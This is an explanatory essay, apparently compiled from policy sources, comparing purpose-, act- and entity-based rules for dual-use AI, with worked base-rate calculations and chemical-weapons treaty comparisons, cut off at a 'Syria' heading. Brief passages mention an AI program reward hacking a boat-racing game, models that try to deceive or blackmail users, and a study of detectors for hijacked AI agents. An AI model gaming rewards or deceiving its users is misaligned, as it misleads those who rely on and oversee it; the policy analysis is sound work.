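# Purpose-based and act-based rules for dual-use AI activities

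## What is the difference between a rule about purpose and a rule about an act?

A technology is dual use when the same materials, knowledge or steps can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Water companies disinfect with chlorine, for example, but it was also the first toxic chemical that armies used on a large scale, in the First World War. A government that wants the benefits without the harm can write rules about purpose or rules about acts. A rule about purpose depends on what an activity is for, so it might let a factory hold chlorine to make plastics but not to fill shells. A rule about an act depends on what someone observably does, so it might require a licence for shipping more than a certain quantity, whatever the reason.

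Governments and companies now have to choose between rules about purpose and rules about acts for artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly in four activities: collecting data, using large amounts of computing power, answering questions about biology, and releasing AI models. In each, harmless and harmful work can look much the same from outside, so how well a rule about purpose can work depends a good deal on whether anyone can verify the purpose.

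### Two senses of "dual use"

In export control, the body of law on what may leave a country, the term has a narrower meaning and covers items with both civilian and military uses. The think tank CFG, in *Double-edged tech*, takes this definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries, and contrasts it with a US regulation on pathogen research that covers anything that might affect public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026), in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, traced the term to a 1993 text on weapons of mass destruction. They found that some later writers had replaced the distinction between civilian and military with one between valuable and "nefarious", and they object that this mixes a moral verdict into a classification. For example, a scanner that checks soldiers for brain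 damage after a blast is military equipment, but few people would call it harmful.

That is a good reason to keep the term descriptive. In the broad sense, "dual use" means only that something can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends, regardless of how likely either use is.

Lists of dual-use goods classify items by their technical specifications, even though governments wrote the lists out of concern about how the items would be used. The University of Manchester's *Who decides what is classed as dual use* advises researchers that classification depends only on these specifications, regardless of the intended end use. An exporter therefore applies the lists by checking an item's data sheet.

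### Purpose, act and entity

Whether a purpose-based rule applies depends on what an activity is for, while an act-based rule depends on what someone observably does, whatever the reason. There are also entity-based rules, which depend on characteristics of the actor, such as a company's size, its nationality, or whether it has passed some vetting.

Financial regulation has long distinguished between activities and entities. Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, count a limit on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house as activity-based, because it constrains only lending. They count a bank's minimum capital requirement as entity-based, because it constrains a combination of things the bank does. This definition is somewhat stricter than "depends on who is acting". IMF staff (2014) illustrated how a rule that covers one type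 of firm misses an activity that moves to another type of firm, and how a rule that covers one activity misses firms that switch to a different activity. Borio and colleagues think regulators can sensibly use both types of rule at once.

The usual division in AI is a little different. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, distinguish rules on models, rules on uses and rules on the companies that build the most powerful systems, and they favour the last. A use is something that happens, and an outsider can often observe it, so "use-based" does not mean "purpose-based". One of their examples is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have covered AI systems with a material effect on people's access to services such as banking and insurance. It is act-based by the definitions above, because a bank that used such a system would have had to write an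 impact assessment however good its motives were.

A purpose can be declared or inferred. A declared purpose is the one the actor states, for example in the "intended use" box on an application form. An inferred purpose is the one somebody else concludes from conduct, context or wording, for example by comparing the form with the applicant's purchases.

### Some AI vocabulary

A model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer. Developers train it by running it on many examples and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Whoever has the weights can run the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines release as making a trained model available for others to use, study, modify or build into their own systems.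 Some developers release a model by publishing its weights, and others by offering it through a service they control.

Training an AI model takes computing power, or compute, which people measure in chips, time or number of calculations. The largest models need thousands of specialised chips working together. Developers can buy these chips or rent them from a cloud provider, a company that sells access to its data centres over the internet. AI companies screen what people ask their models using classifiers, which are automated systems that sort requests or answers into allowed and restricted.

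### One rental under four rules

Suppose a company rents 5,000 advanced chips from a cloud provider for a month. It could be a vaccine company that wants to train a protein model. It could be a front company for a weapons programme, which also tells the provider it is working on vaccines. Or it could be an online retailer, headquartered in a country under export restrictions, that wants better product recommendations. A legislator could write a rule for such rentals in four ways.

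| Rule turns on | Wording | Whom it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | Every customer must state a purpose, and providers must refuse anyone who states a weapons purpose | None of the three |
| Inferred purpose | Providers must refuse a customer if they have reason to believe that the work is for weapons | The front company, if it leaves signs; perhaps the vaccine company too |
| Amount of compute | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations needs a licence | Any of the three that passes the number |
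| Who the customer is | Companies with headquarters in listed countries need a licence | The retailer |

The declaration rule stops only weapons makers who state their purpose truthfully, and presumably few would. It still has some value because the front company has put a lie in writing, and a prosecutor may find it easier to prove the lie than to prove that the company was making a weapon.

Under the inference rule, the outcome depends on what the provider can see. It might notice that the front company has no laboratory or publications and that a payment came from an unrelated firm. It might also notice that the vaccine company has uploaded genomes of dangerous viruses, which would be expected of both a vaccine company and a weapons programme. The chips themselves are little help because, as CFG notes, existing chips lack the mechanisms that would let an outsider remotely verify their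 location and exact use.

The compute rule borrows its number from the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has "high impact capabilities". Take a chip that can perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second, roughly the peak rating of Nvidia's H100. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the rental comes to

5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 × 10⁶ = 1.3 × 10²⁵ calculations,

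which is just over the line. But training runs do not reach peak speed. At 40 per cent of it the total is about 5 × 10²⁴, and the customer needs no licence. The outcome depends on engineering, and vaccines, weapons and shopping have nothing to do with it.

Supporters count that indifference as a strength. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), regulators can easily verify compute thresholds and apply them without considering the full range of AI applications, though this risks overregulating benign uses and creating loopholes. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) is more critical, arguing that policymakers chose compute because they could measure it, and so came to define the most advanced AI by its inputs instead of its observed effects. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) holds that any useful threshold has to compromise between what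 deserves scrutiny and what can be measured.

However, regulators don't always observe what is observable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. In practice, then, the regulator receives a declaration under this rule too. It is a better declaration than a statement about vaccines because it gives a quantity, which an auditor could in principle compare with the number of chips used and the hours they ran.

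The customer rule is simple to apply to an honest company, but it catches the retailer, whose project poses very little risk. The weapons programme passes if it has registered its front company in an unlisted country and hidden who owns it.

### Where purpose enters a rule

Purpose can determine whether a rule applies. Both purpose rules in the table work this way. So did the European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act, whose framework centred on the "intended purpose" of a system, according to Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*.

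Purpose can also serve as an exception to a rule triggered by something else, such as a rule that everyone above a compute threshold needs a licence unless they are doing medical research. The burden of proof then usually shifts from the authorities, who would otherwise have to show a bad purpose, to the customer, who has to show a good one. The Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion works this way. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities consistent with that purpose. Many civil AI laws make an exception for military use. The Atlantic Council's *Second order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) warns that the boundaries of such exceptions are porous at best, because the same technology has both civil and military uses.

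Alternatively, a rule can leave purpose to be proved afterwards. Nobody screens the rental, but renting chips with the intention of building a weapon is a crime, and a prosecutor who later learns of the project has to prove that intention from messages, code and purchases. Identity fraud, which Ball and Ramakrishnan mention among the harmful uses of AI that are already illegal, works much like this. No one licenses the computer, and the court looks at what the defendant was trying to do with it. By then there is far more evidence than a cloud provider has when it takes the order, and there may also be a victim.

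Most real laws mix these elements, and their labels can mislead. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, introduced *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule covering almost the same rental as the one described above. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they have "knowledge" that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or other listed countries. The Bureau calls this an end-use control. In export law, the end use is what an exported item will be used for, and the end user is whoever will use it. But the "use" here is service to a certain class of customer, so the rule is largely entity-based.

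The rule also has an act-based part. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit and 5,000 exceed it more than six times over. The threshold is based on capacity rather than work done, so the speed of the training run no longer matters. The rule makes an exception based on purpose for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers and social media companies. The retailer in the example would be covered because of its address and its 5,000 chips, but it is exempt because of what it wants them for.

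An earlier US rule on chips for China, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, caps the quantity at half of what the seller ships to US customers. It also bans certain end uses and end users, and adds customer checks against unauthorised remote access.

Even a rule meant to avoid the question of purpose may still depend on it. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for an entity-based law, which would cover any developer that spends, or "plans to spend", more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. They define that research as activity with the "express or foreseeable aim" of giving a model broad intellectual abilities, so the definition depends on a purpose that the developer has declared or that someone else must infer. This will seldom cause difficulty at a billion dollars a year, because nobody spends that much on AI unintentionally.

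### Why purpose is hard to pin down in AI

Purpose is easiest to establish when a thing has few uses, as with a shell casing filled with nerve agent. A general-purpose model is nearly the opposite, because it can write a letter, check a contract and explain how a virus enters a cell, all with the same weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that legislators will struggle to foresee its uses. *Ethical prompting*, an article on AI in war, observes that people can turn reprogrammable models to a new use almost instantly, whereas older dual-use technologies took longer to convert. Data sets also have no purpose of their own, and next year's user of the vaccine company's virus genomes may have a different purpose from this year's.

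Purpose can change after a transaction. Suppose the vaccine company was honest when it rented the chips, but a new owner later uses the finished model to work on toxins. Even the most thorough check at the time of the rental would have found no harmful purpose. A rule can attach duties to the later change, as the Bureau of Industry and Security did by requiring data centres to get a licence if they begin serving the listed customers after the chips arrive. Such duties are harder to enforce for copied model weights, which, unlike a data centre, have no fixed location or operator whom officials can contact.

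A rule about purpose also has to specify whose purpose counts. An organisation can state its purpose truthfully while an employee uses its idle chips overnight for a personal project. Hordern, of the law firm Taylor Wessing, says in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that companies are trying to anticipate unpermitted uses of AI tools through policies and training. If only the company's purpose counts, the rule does not cover the employee's project, but if the employee's purpose counts, the company is responsible for something it did not know about and may have forbidden.

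AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, further separate the person from the act. A researcher might tell an agent to finish a training run by Friday as cheaply as possible. The agent finds a cloud provider, opens an account and fills in the box for intended use, so a model has written the declared purpose, perhaps from instructions that never mentioned one. Purpose is also harder to infer if the user divides the work among several agents, because a provider that sees one fragment must infer the purpose from that alone. Dividing the work makes a compute rule harder to apply too. If ten agents each rent 500 chips from a different provider, the total is still 5,000, but someone has to know that the ten orders belong together to count them that way.

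## What mistakes does each kind of rule make?

Suppose a regulator does find out that the ten agents' orders belong together, and counts all 5,000 chips. The compute rule can still give the wrong answer, because the number of calculations is only a proxy, an easily measured substitute for what the legislator wants to control, in this case dangerous models. Most act-based rules rely on a proxy. A purpose-based rule aims at the harm more directly, but whoever applies it depends on evidence that the actor largely controls. So both kinds of rule produce false positives, which are harmless cases that a rule catches, and false negatives, which are harmful cases that it misses.

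### When a proxy fails

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), compares such rules to a well-known accident in AI training. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for points, assuming it would collect them by finishing the course quickly. The program scored more by circling through the same bonuses, even as it crashed into other boats and occasionally caught fire. Governance misspecification is the legal counterpart, in which a law relies on a proxy that fails to serve the law's purpose.

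The article takes two terms from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. An overinclusive rule covers things that an ideal rule would leave alone, and an underinclusive rule leaves out things that an ideal rule would cover. H.L.A. Hart's famous example is a ban on vehicles in a park. If the aim is to spare visitors diesel fumes, the ban is overinclusive because it keeps out electric cars. If the aim is to stop loud music, it is underinclusive because anyone can carry in a loudspeaker. Some error is usually worth accepting. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but drivers and police find it much easier to apply than an instruction to drive safely.

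Overinclusion tends to be noticed quickly because the people it affects complain. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it included new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it. Underinclusion can leave a law with no effect. In 1992 the US Congress required royalties on digital audio recorders, but its definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. Within a few years a court held that the law did not cover an early MP3 player, and noted that it would not cover any device if the music passed through a computer first.

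Some people also design their conduct to fall just outside a rule. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit. These missiles complied with the treaty and evaded the American early-warning system. The law professor Dan Burk calls such conduct "perverse innovation". *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* illustrates his term with EU legislation on genetically modified crops, which targets crops altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as those the law covers.

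Technical progress can ruin a proxy even if nobody is trying to evade it. In 1991 US export controls defined a supercomputer as one that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. The government raised the threshold six times between 1994 and 2000, to 85,000 million. By the late 1990s buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, much as the ten agents split one large rental into small ones. Even so, the government kept this type of control until 2006.

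A compute threshold for AI can cover too much and too little at the same time. Cheaper chips bring more ordinary projects above a fixed threshold, while better algorithms let capable models stay below it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that these two trends together cut the cost of training a model to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the more recent example of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. That same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many of the largest ones at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Models of this type owe much of their ability to reasoning at length before they answer, which uses compute when the model runs rather than when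 it trains.

Some acts are also hard to define. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) considers proposals to ban recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves the process of making better AI. He is not sure what a ban would prohibit, and asks whether it would cover a developer who uses a coding agent to improve a training pipeline.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers also use "rule" in a narrower sense, as the opposite of a standard. A speed limit is a rule because the legislature settles its content before anyone drives. "Drive safely" is a standard because a court decides what it means when it judges a particular accident. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses the choice between them in terms of cost. Rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to apply, both for people who want to know what they may do and for the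 courts that later judge their conduct.

Rules therefore suit situations that come up often. If working out a rule in advance costs $10 million and saves $100 each time someone applies it, the rule pays for itself after 100,000 cases. A company whose AI model answers millions of questions a day would pass that number within hours, and it could hardly hold a hearing on each question. The largest training runs are much rarer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that only a few companies can carry them out, and only once or twice a year. With perhaps a dozen cases a year, officials can afford to apply a standard to each one.

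Both act-based and purpose-based provisions can be written as rules or as standards. A closed list of permitted purposes on an order form is a rule, whereas a duty to take reasonable care when training a model is a standard about conduct. SB 1047 combined the two, using a numerical trigger to impose a duty to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms" such as mass casualties. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that US senators were negotiating a draft with a duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* notes that, strictly speaking, over- and underinclusion come from using rules instead of standards, not from regulating technology. It still expects technical regulation to consist mostly of rules, because legislators choose such regulation for being easy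 to administer.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule if they can easily find out how it applies to them. This is useful when people want to comply, but a precise line also helps people looking for a way around it. After the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. The Commerce Department banned those sales a year later. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said that if companies redesigned a chip around a cut line, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Her warning made the control somewhat more like a standard, because sellers could no longer rely on the published threshold.

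*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends quick updates of this kind, along with regular reviews and a clause in each law stating its purpose, so that courts can interpret technical terms accordingly. The clause states the legislature's purpose, so the law can still apply regardless of what the buyer wants the chips for. The article concedes that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work, and that agencies often treat reviews as a formality. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, doubt that replacing one measure with a better one is enough, because AI developers organise their work around the tests they expect to face, and the new measure then degrades too.

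### Why most flags are wrong

A purpose-based rule avoids some of these mistakes, at least in principle. If the law forbids helping a weapons programme, redesigning the chip doesn't make that help legal. But the evidence of purpose comes from the customer, who writes the declaration and chooses which files to upload, so a careful liar may look more trustworthy than an honest but disorganised scientist.

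Legislators can also misjudge wording about purpose. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 banned tools "primarily designed" to decrypt copyrighted material. Its drafters had physical boxes in mind, but pirates used free software. Courts applied the ban to computer code and even to links to it, which put the law in tension with constitutional protection of speech.

Even good evidence about purpose runs into a problem of numbers. Suppose an AI company receives 1,000,000 questions about biology, each from a different person, and 10 of these people mean harm. The base rate, the share of cases that are harmful before any screening, is then 1 in 100,000. The company has a filter that catches 95 per cent of the malicious questions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. All these figures are illustrative. They give

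10 × 0.95 = 9.5 correct flags and

999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 wrong flags.

Nine or ten of about 10,000 flags are correct. For half to be correct, the filter would have to wrongly flag no more than about one honest question in 100,000.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor AI models, gives the general formula. Write π for the base rate, Se for the share of harmful cases that the filter catches, and Sp for the share of harmless cases that it lets through. Then

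share of flags that are right = (π × Se) / (π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)).

When harmful cases are very rare, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless Sp is extremely close to 1.

Tests of real detectors show the same pattern. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined systems for detecting when an attacker has taken over an AI agent. When 2 per cent of cases were attacks, one detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1 per cent, only 0.4 per cent of its alerts were right. At the 2 per cent rate, 11.7 per cent of alerts were right when the harmless cases were ordinary ones, but only 3.9 per cent when they were all hard to tell from attacks. A vaccine company that uploads virus genomes would be a similarly hard case. *PhreshPhish* (2025) found that every detector of fraudulent websites it tested got worse as such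 sites became rarer.

A single overall score can hide the difference. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a simulated search for disloyal employees, two AI models got the same score, although their false-positive rates were 2.1 per cent and 81.3 per cent.

A filter can still be worth having even if most of its flags are wrong. The one in the example cuts the number of questions a reviewer would have to read to find a malicious one from about 100,000 to about 1,000. If the company refuses every flagged question, it turns away about 1,050 honest people for each malicious one. On these numbers, refusal makes sense only if answering a malicious question does more than 1,050 times as much harm as refusing an honest one. That could easily be true of requests for help with a pandemic weapon, but not of requests for help with shoplifting.

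Base rates also affect act-based rules. A filter might recognise questions about making a virus more contagious without a single mistake. But if almost everyone who asks is a virologist or a student, almost everyone it stops is harmless. These false positives come from the rule itself, not from errors in applying it.

The base rate is probably the least reliable number in any such calculation, because outsiders know little about what people do with AI models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites a 2024 index in which developers scored an average of 15 per cent for transparency about downstream impact, the lowest of any area.

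### What a declaration is worth

Suppose the company instead drops the filter and asks everyone to state a purpose. Of the honest people, 99 per cent claim a legitimate purpose and the rest state none. Of the malicious people, 90 per cent also claim a legitimate purpose, since lying is easy. The claimants then include 9 malicious people and about 990,000 honest ones. The chance that a claimant is malicious is about 1 in 110,000, only slightly lower than the 1 in 100,000 chance for everyone asked.

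The general formula is

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if malicious ÷ chance of the evidence if honest).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the ratio for the claim is 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.91. The company learns more from an empty box, which has a ratio of 0.10 ÷ 0.01 = 10, but still only about 1 in 10,000 people who leave it empty is malicious.

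A check works better if honest people can pass it much more easily than malicious people can. For instance, the company might ask for a letter from an employer's biosafety officer. Suppose 80 per cent of honest people and 5 per cent of malicious people get through. The likelihood ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.80, or 1/16, and the odds that someone who passes is malicious fall to 1 in 1.6 million. But the check also excludes a fifth of the honest people, about 200,000, presumably including many students and others who have no employer to write the letter.

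| The company turns away | Malicious people stopped | Honest people stopped | Honest people stopped per malicious one | Odds among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone the filter flags | 9.5 | 10,000 | 1,050 | 1 in 2 million |
| Anyone who claims no legitimate purpose | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 110,000 |
| Anyone who fails the check | 9.5 | 200,000 | 21,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |

The filter does best here, but the result depends on the invented error rates. If the filter wrongly flagged 20 per cent of honest questions, it would do no better than the check. The company could also require the letter only from people the filter flags. If the check worked as well on flagged people as on everyone else, the two together would stop 9 malicious people and about 2,000 honest ones.

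Malicious people will also adapt. If someone could keep rephrasing a question, and each version had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting past the filter, 14 versions would give them a better than even chance of success. Someone with a forged letter might be able to use it indefinitely.

### Uses, models or developers

People who disagree about what AI law should cover partly disagree about which of these errors to accept. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* argues for regulating uses. Systems built to screen tenants or job applicants raise similar concerns about fairness, so one law can sensibly cover them. A general-purpose model can also write children's stories and draft legal documents, which raise different concerns. These uses share only the model's technical properties, such as its size, so a law about the model ends up "broad in scope, but shallow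 in substance". Lorica also prefers to apply existing laws within each sector.

This approach works well when the use is visible. A bank can hardly hide that it makes loans, so regulators don't have to search for it among many honest customers. The approach works badly for a secret weapons project, which the regulator may not detect until late. The paper acknowledges this and would allow technical proxies as a last resort, if regulating uses is impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. It suggests that biological weapons might meet these conditions.

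It also recommends looking at the whole chain of steps that leads to a harm. For a biological weapon, the chain runs from an idea to genetic data, then to a live organism, which someone has to grow, test and spread. Fewer honest people reach the later steps, which gives some support for acting there. Suppose that 1,000 of the honest people in the example and 5 of the malicious ones go on to order a controlled biological material. A filter with the same error rates would raise about 5 correct flags and 10 wrong ones, so about a third would be right. But the other 5 malicious people would never face the check, and the paper warns that AI could help people make weapons from uncontrolled materials.

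Ball and Ramakrishnan object to use-based rules mainly because they burden so many people. The Texas bill HB 1709 covered final decisions and also the small decisions leading up to them. A company that advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because an algorithm would choose who saw the ad. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers arise during training, before there are any users, and that users can do little about a model that tries to deceive or blackmail them.

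The best argument for regulating models is that governments can anticipate the large ones. As *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains, large-scale training requires scarce chips and energy, which regulators can track, and the amount of compute roughly predicts the model's capabilities. There are also few false positives because there are few large training runs. If a dozen runs a year all proved harmless, regulators would have done a dozen unnecessary reviews. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California's draft, defends thresholds as a way to keep policy narrow and proportionate, but warns that fixed numbers go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the compute used in the initial phase of training as an example of a proxy that went wrong.

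Counting the compute is also hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed runs or the compute used to generate artificial training data. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), which favours rules on the most advanced models to complement rules on uses, mentions other possible triggers, including the number of users and dangerous capabilities. But Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a trigger based on dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them.

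A rule about models also does not by itself separate the 10 malicious people from the 999,990 others, since they all use the same model. It can require the developer to install a filter, but the developer must then handle the 10,000 wrong flags. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* reports critics' view that constraining models can hold back useful applications while doing little to prevent harm, and finds many of their arguments compelling.

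Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer instead. Their best argument is that many risks don't come from any single model. A company might fail to guard a valuable algorithm or to vet its staff, or it might combine a capable agent with a weaker model that knows dangerous biology. Companies also change more slowly than models, so a trigger based on annual spending should need less updating. And if a company has to report regularly on its activities, nobody has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

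Some drafts in the US Congress take a similar direction. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) describes one that focuses on developers of the most powerful models and leaves out most companies that only use them. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that one of the 11 would require developers of advanced AI to accept outside audits and report incidents, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a reply to a later post by Ball, objects that the debate tends to treat AI as a single thing to govern. It argues that any risk can then justify sweeping oversight, and that many proposals look much less precise once the layers of the technology are separated.

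A spending trigger produces few false positives, because Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten companies at the frontier in the United States. A developer might try to split its spending among several subsidiaries, but courts can already treat related companies as one, and with so few companies the attempt would be obvious. False negatives are the bigger worry. If 3 of the 10 malicious people switch to a model from a smaller developer that the law doesn't cover, a filter that catches 95 per cent at the large developers will stop fewer than 7 of the 10. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier. They think strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work, so they put more weight on making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

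## How do weapons treaties police a purpose they cannot see?

Ball and Ramakrishnan would confine AI rules to five or ten large developers, but the negotiators of weapons treaties could not limit their rules to so few. Thousands of factories handle chemicals that can kill people, nearly all for ordinary reasons, and hospital laboratories routinely grow dangerous bacteria to diagnose patients. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons therefore make purpose part of the definition of a weapon. Governments also tried to distinguish nuclear explosions by purpose, but later gave that up.

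### Types and quantities

The Chemical Weapons Convention, administered by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. Its general purpose criterion, in Article II, counts toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons unless they are meant for a permitted purpose, and the exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, permanently harm or temporarily incapacitate people or animals through its action on life processes, so the definition includes chemicals that nobody has made yet. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, regards covering such chemicals as one of the criterion's key roles.

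The Chemical Weapons Convention permits peaceful purposes such as industry, farming, research and medicine. It also permits protection against toxic chemicals, law enforcement, including domestic riot control, and military uses that do not depend on toxicity. For example, an army may keep a toxic fuel if it intends only to burn it.

An owner must have a permitted purpose for a chemical and hold only types and quantities consistent with that purpose. Inspectors cannot see the owner's intention, but they can check what is in the warehouse. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* gives the example of using nerve gas to capture escaping prisoners. Capturing them is law enforcement, which is a permitted purpose, but nerve gas is the wrong type of chemical for it.

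Checking quantities is mostly bookkeeping. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is an ingredient of some inks and also a precursor of mustard gas. Suppose a factory that says it makes ink buys 50 tonnes in a year and has 5 tonnes left at the end. It has sold 300 tonnes of ink containing 10 per cent thiodiglycol, which accounts for 30 tonnes. That leaves

50 − 5 − 30 = 15 tonnes

unexplained. An inspector can ask where they went without knowing anything about the manager's state of mind. The answer may be harmless, such as a spoiled batch, but a spoiled batch of that size should have left records too.

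This method suits the search for a military arsenal, which takes tonnes of a chemical, but it is nearly useless against an assassin, who needs only milligrams. In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog from Central and South America. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), laboratories have synthesised epibatidine since the 1990s in the search for new painkillers, but researchers gave up on it because it was too toxic. A few milligrams in a drug company's freezer would once have looked like ordinary research. The Director-General told the five governments that any toxic chemical, whatever its origin, becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses it to kill or harm people. In such a case the use proves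 the purpose, but only after someone has been poisoned.

### Three lists and an inspectorate

Inspectors can't visit everyone who owns a toxic chemical, because that would include every household with bleach. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore uses three lists, called schedules, and a broad category for other organic chemicals to determine which sites governments must report.

| Category | Examples | Civilian use | Main limit or reporting duty |
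|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, ricin | Very little | A country may hold no more than 1 tonne in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Moderate | Report sites above a set amount, which is 1 tonne a year for most precursors |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Large | Report sites that make more than 30 tonnes a year |
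| Other organic chemicals | Many solvents and pesticides | Very large | Report sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

Outside Schedule 1, these duties depend on tonnage, whatever the chemical is for. They add an act-based layer to a purpose-based definition.

As Trapp explains, any toxic chemical that someone acquires for use as a weapon is a chemical weapon, whether or not it is on the schedules. The U.S. government nevertheless expected most countries to focus on the schedules when deciding what counts as a weapon, and the schedules have gaps. Chlorine is on none of them and is not organic, so a government need not report a plant that makes only chlorine. Syrian forces dropped cylinders of chlorine from helicopters. Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, but no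 agent of that family was on Schedule 1 until 2020. The general purpose criterion covered both chlorine and the Novichok agent from the start.

Governments have to report every year, and the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) covers forecasts as well as past activities. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025* records that Britain declared its 2024 activities in March 2025 and its plans for 2026 that August and September. A forecast commits the government to a declared purpose in advance. If a government forecasts that a factory will use 30 tonnes of a chemical and the factory uses 50, someone has to explain the difference.

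Inspectors then visit some of the declared sites, where they look at buildings and equipment, read records, interview staff and sometimes take samples. Trapp compares this to risk assessment and spot checks, because there are too many chemicals in too many places for strict accounting. The usual target is 241 industry inspections a year, a pace the pandemic interrupted. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) lists 200 planned inspections for 2025, 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Only six of the 2025 missions involved sampling and analysis, so on the rest inspectors presumably relied on what they could see and read.

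At the end of 1999, almost a third of members' initial declarations were still missing, often because governments did not know what they had to do or lacked the staff and laws to do it. A missing declaration was therefore poor evidence of a hidden weapons programme. Administrative capacity is still a problem. In November 2025, 62 of the 193 members had no law, or only a partial one, to apply the treaty's bans to people and companies on their territory.

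The treaty provides challenge inspections for suspected cheating. Any member can demand that inspectors visit a site in another member state, declared or not. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the visit only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes. This power is formally strong, but no member had ever used it when the Syrian case arose.

### Syria

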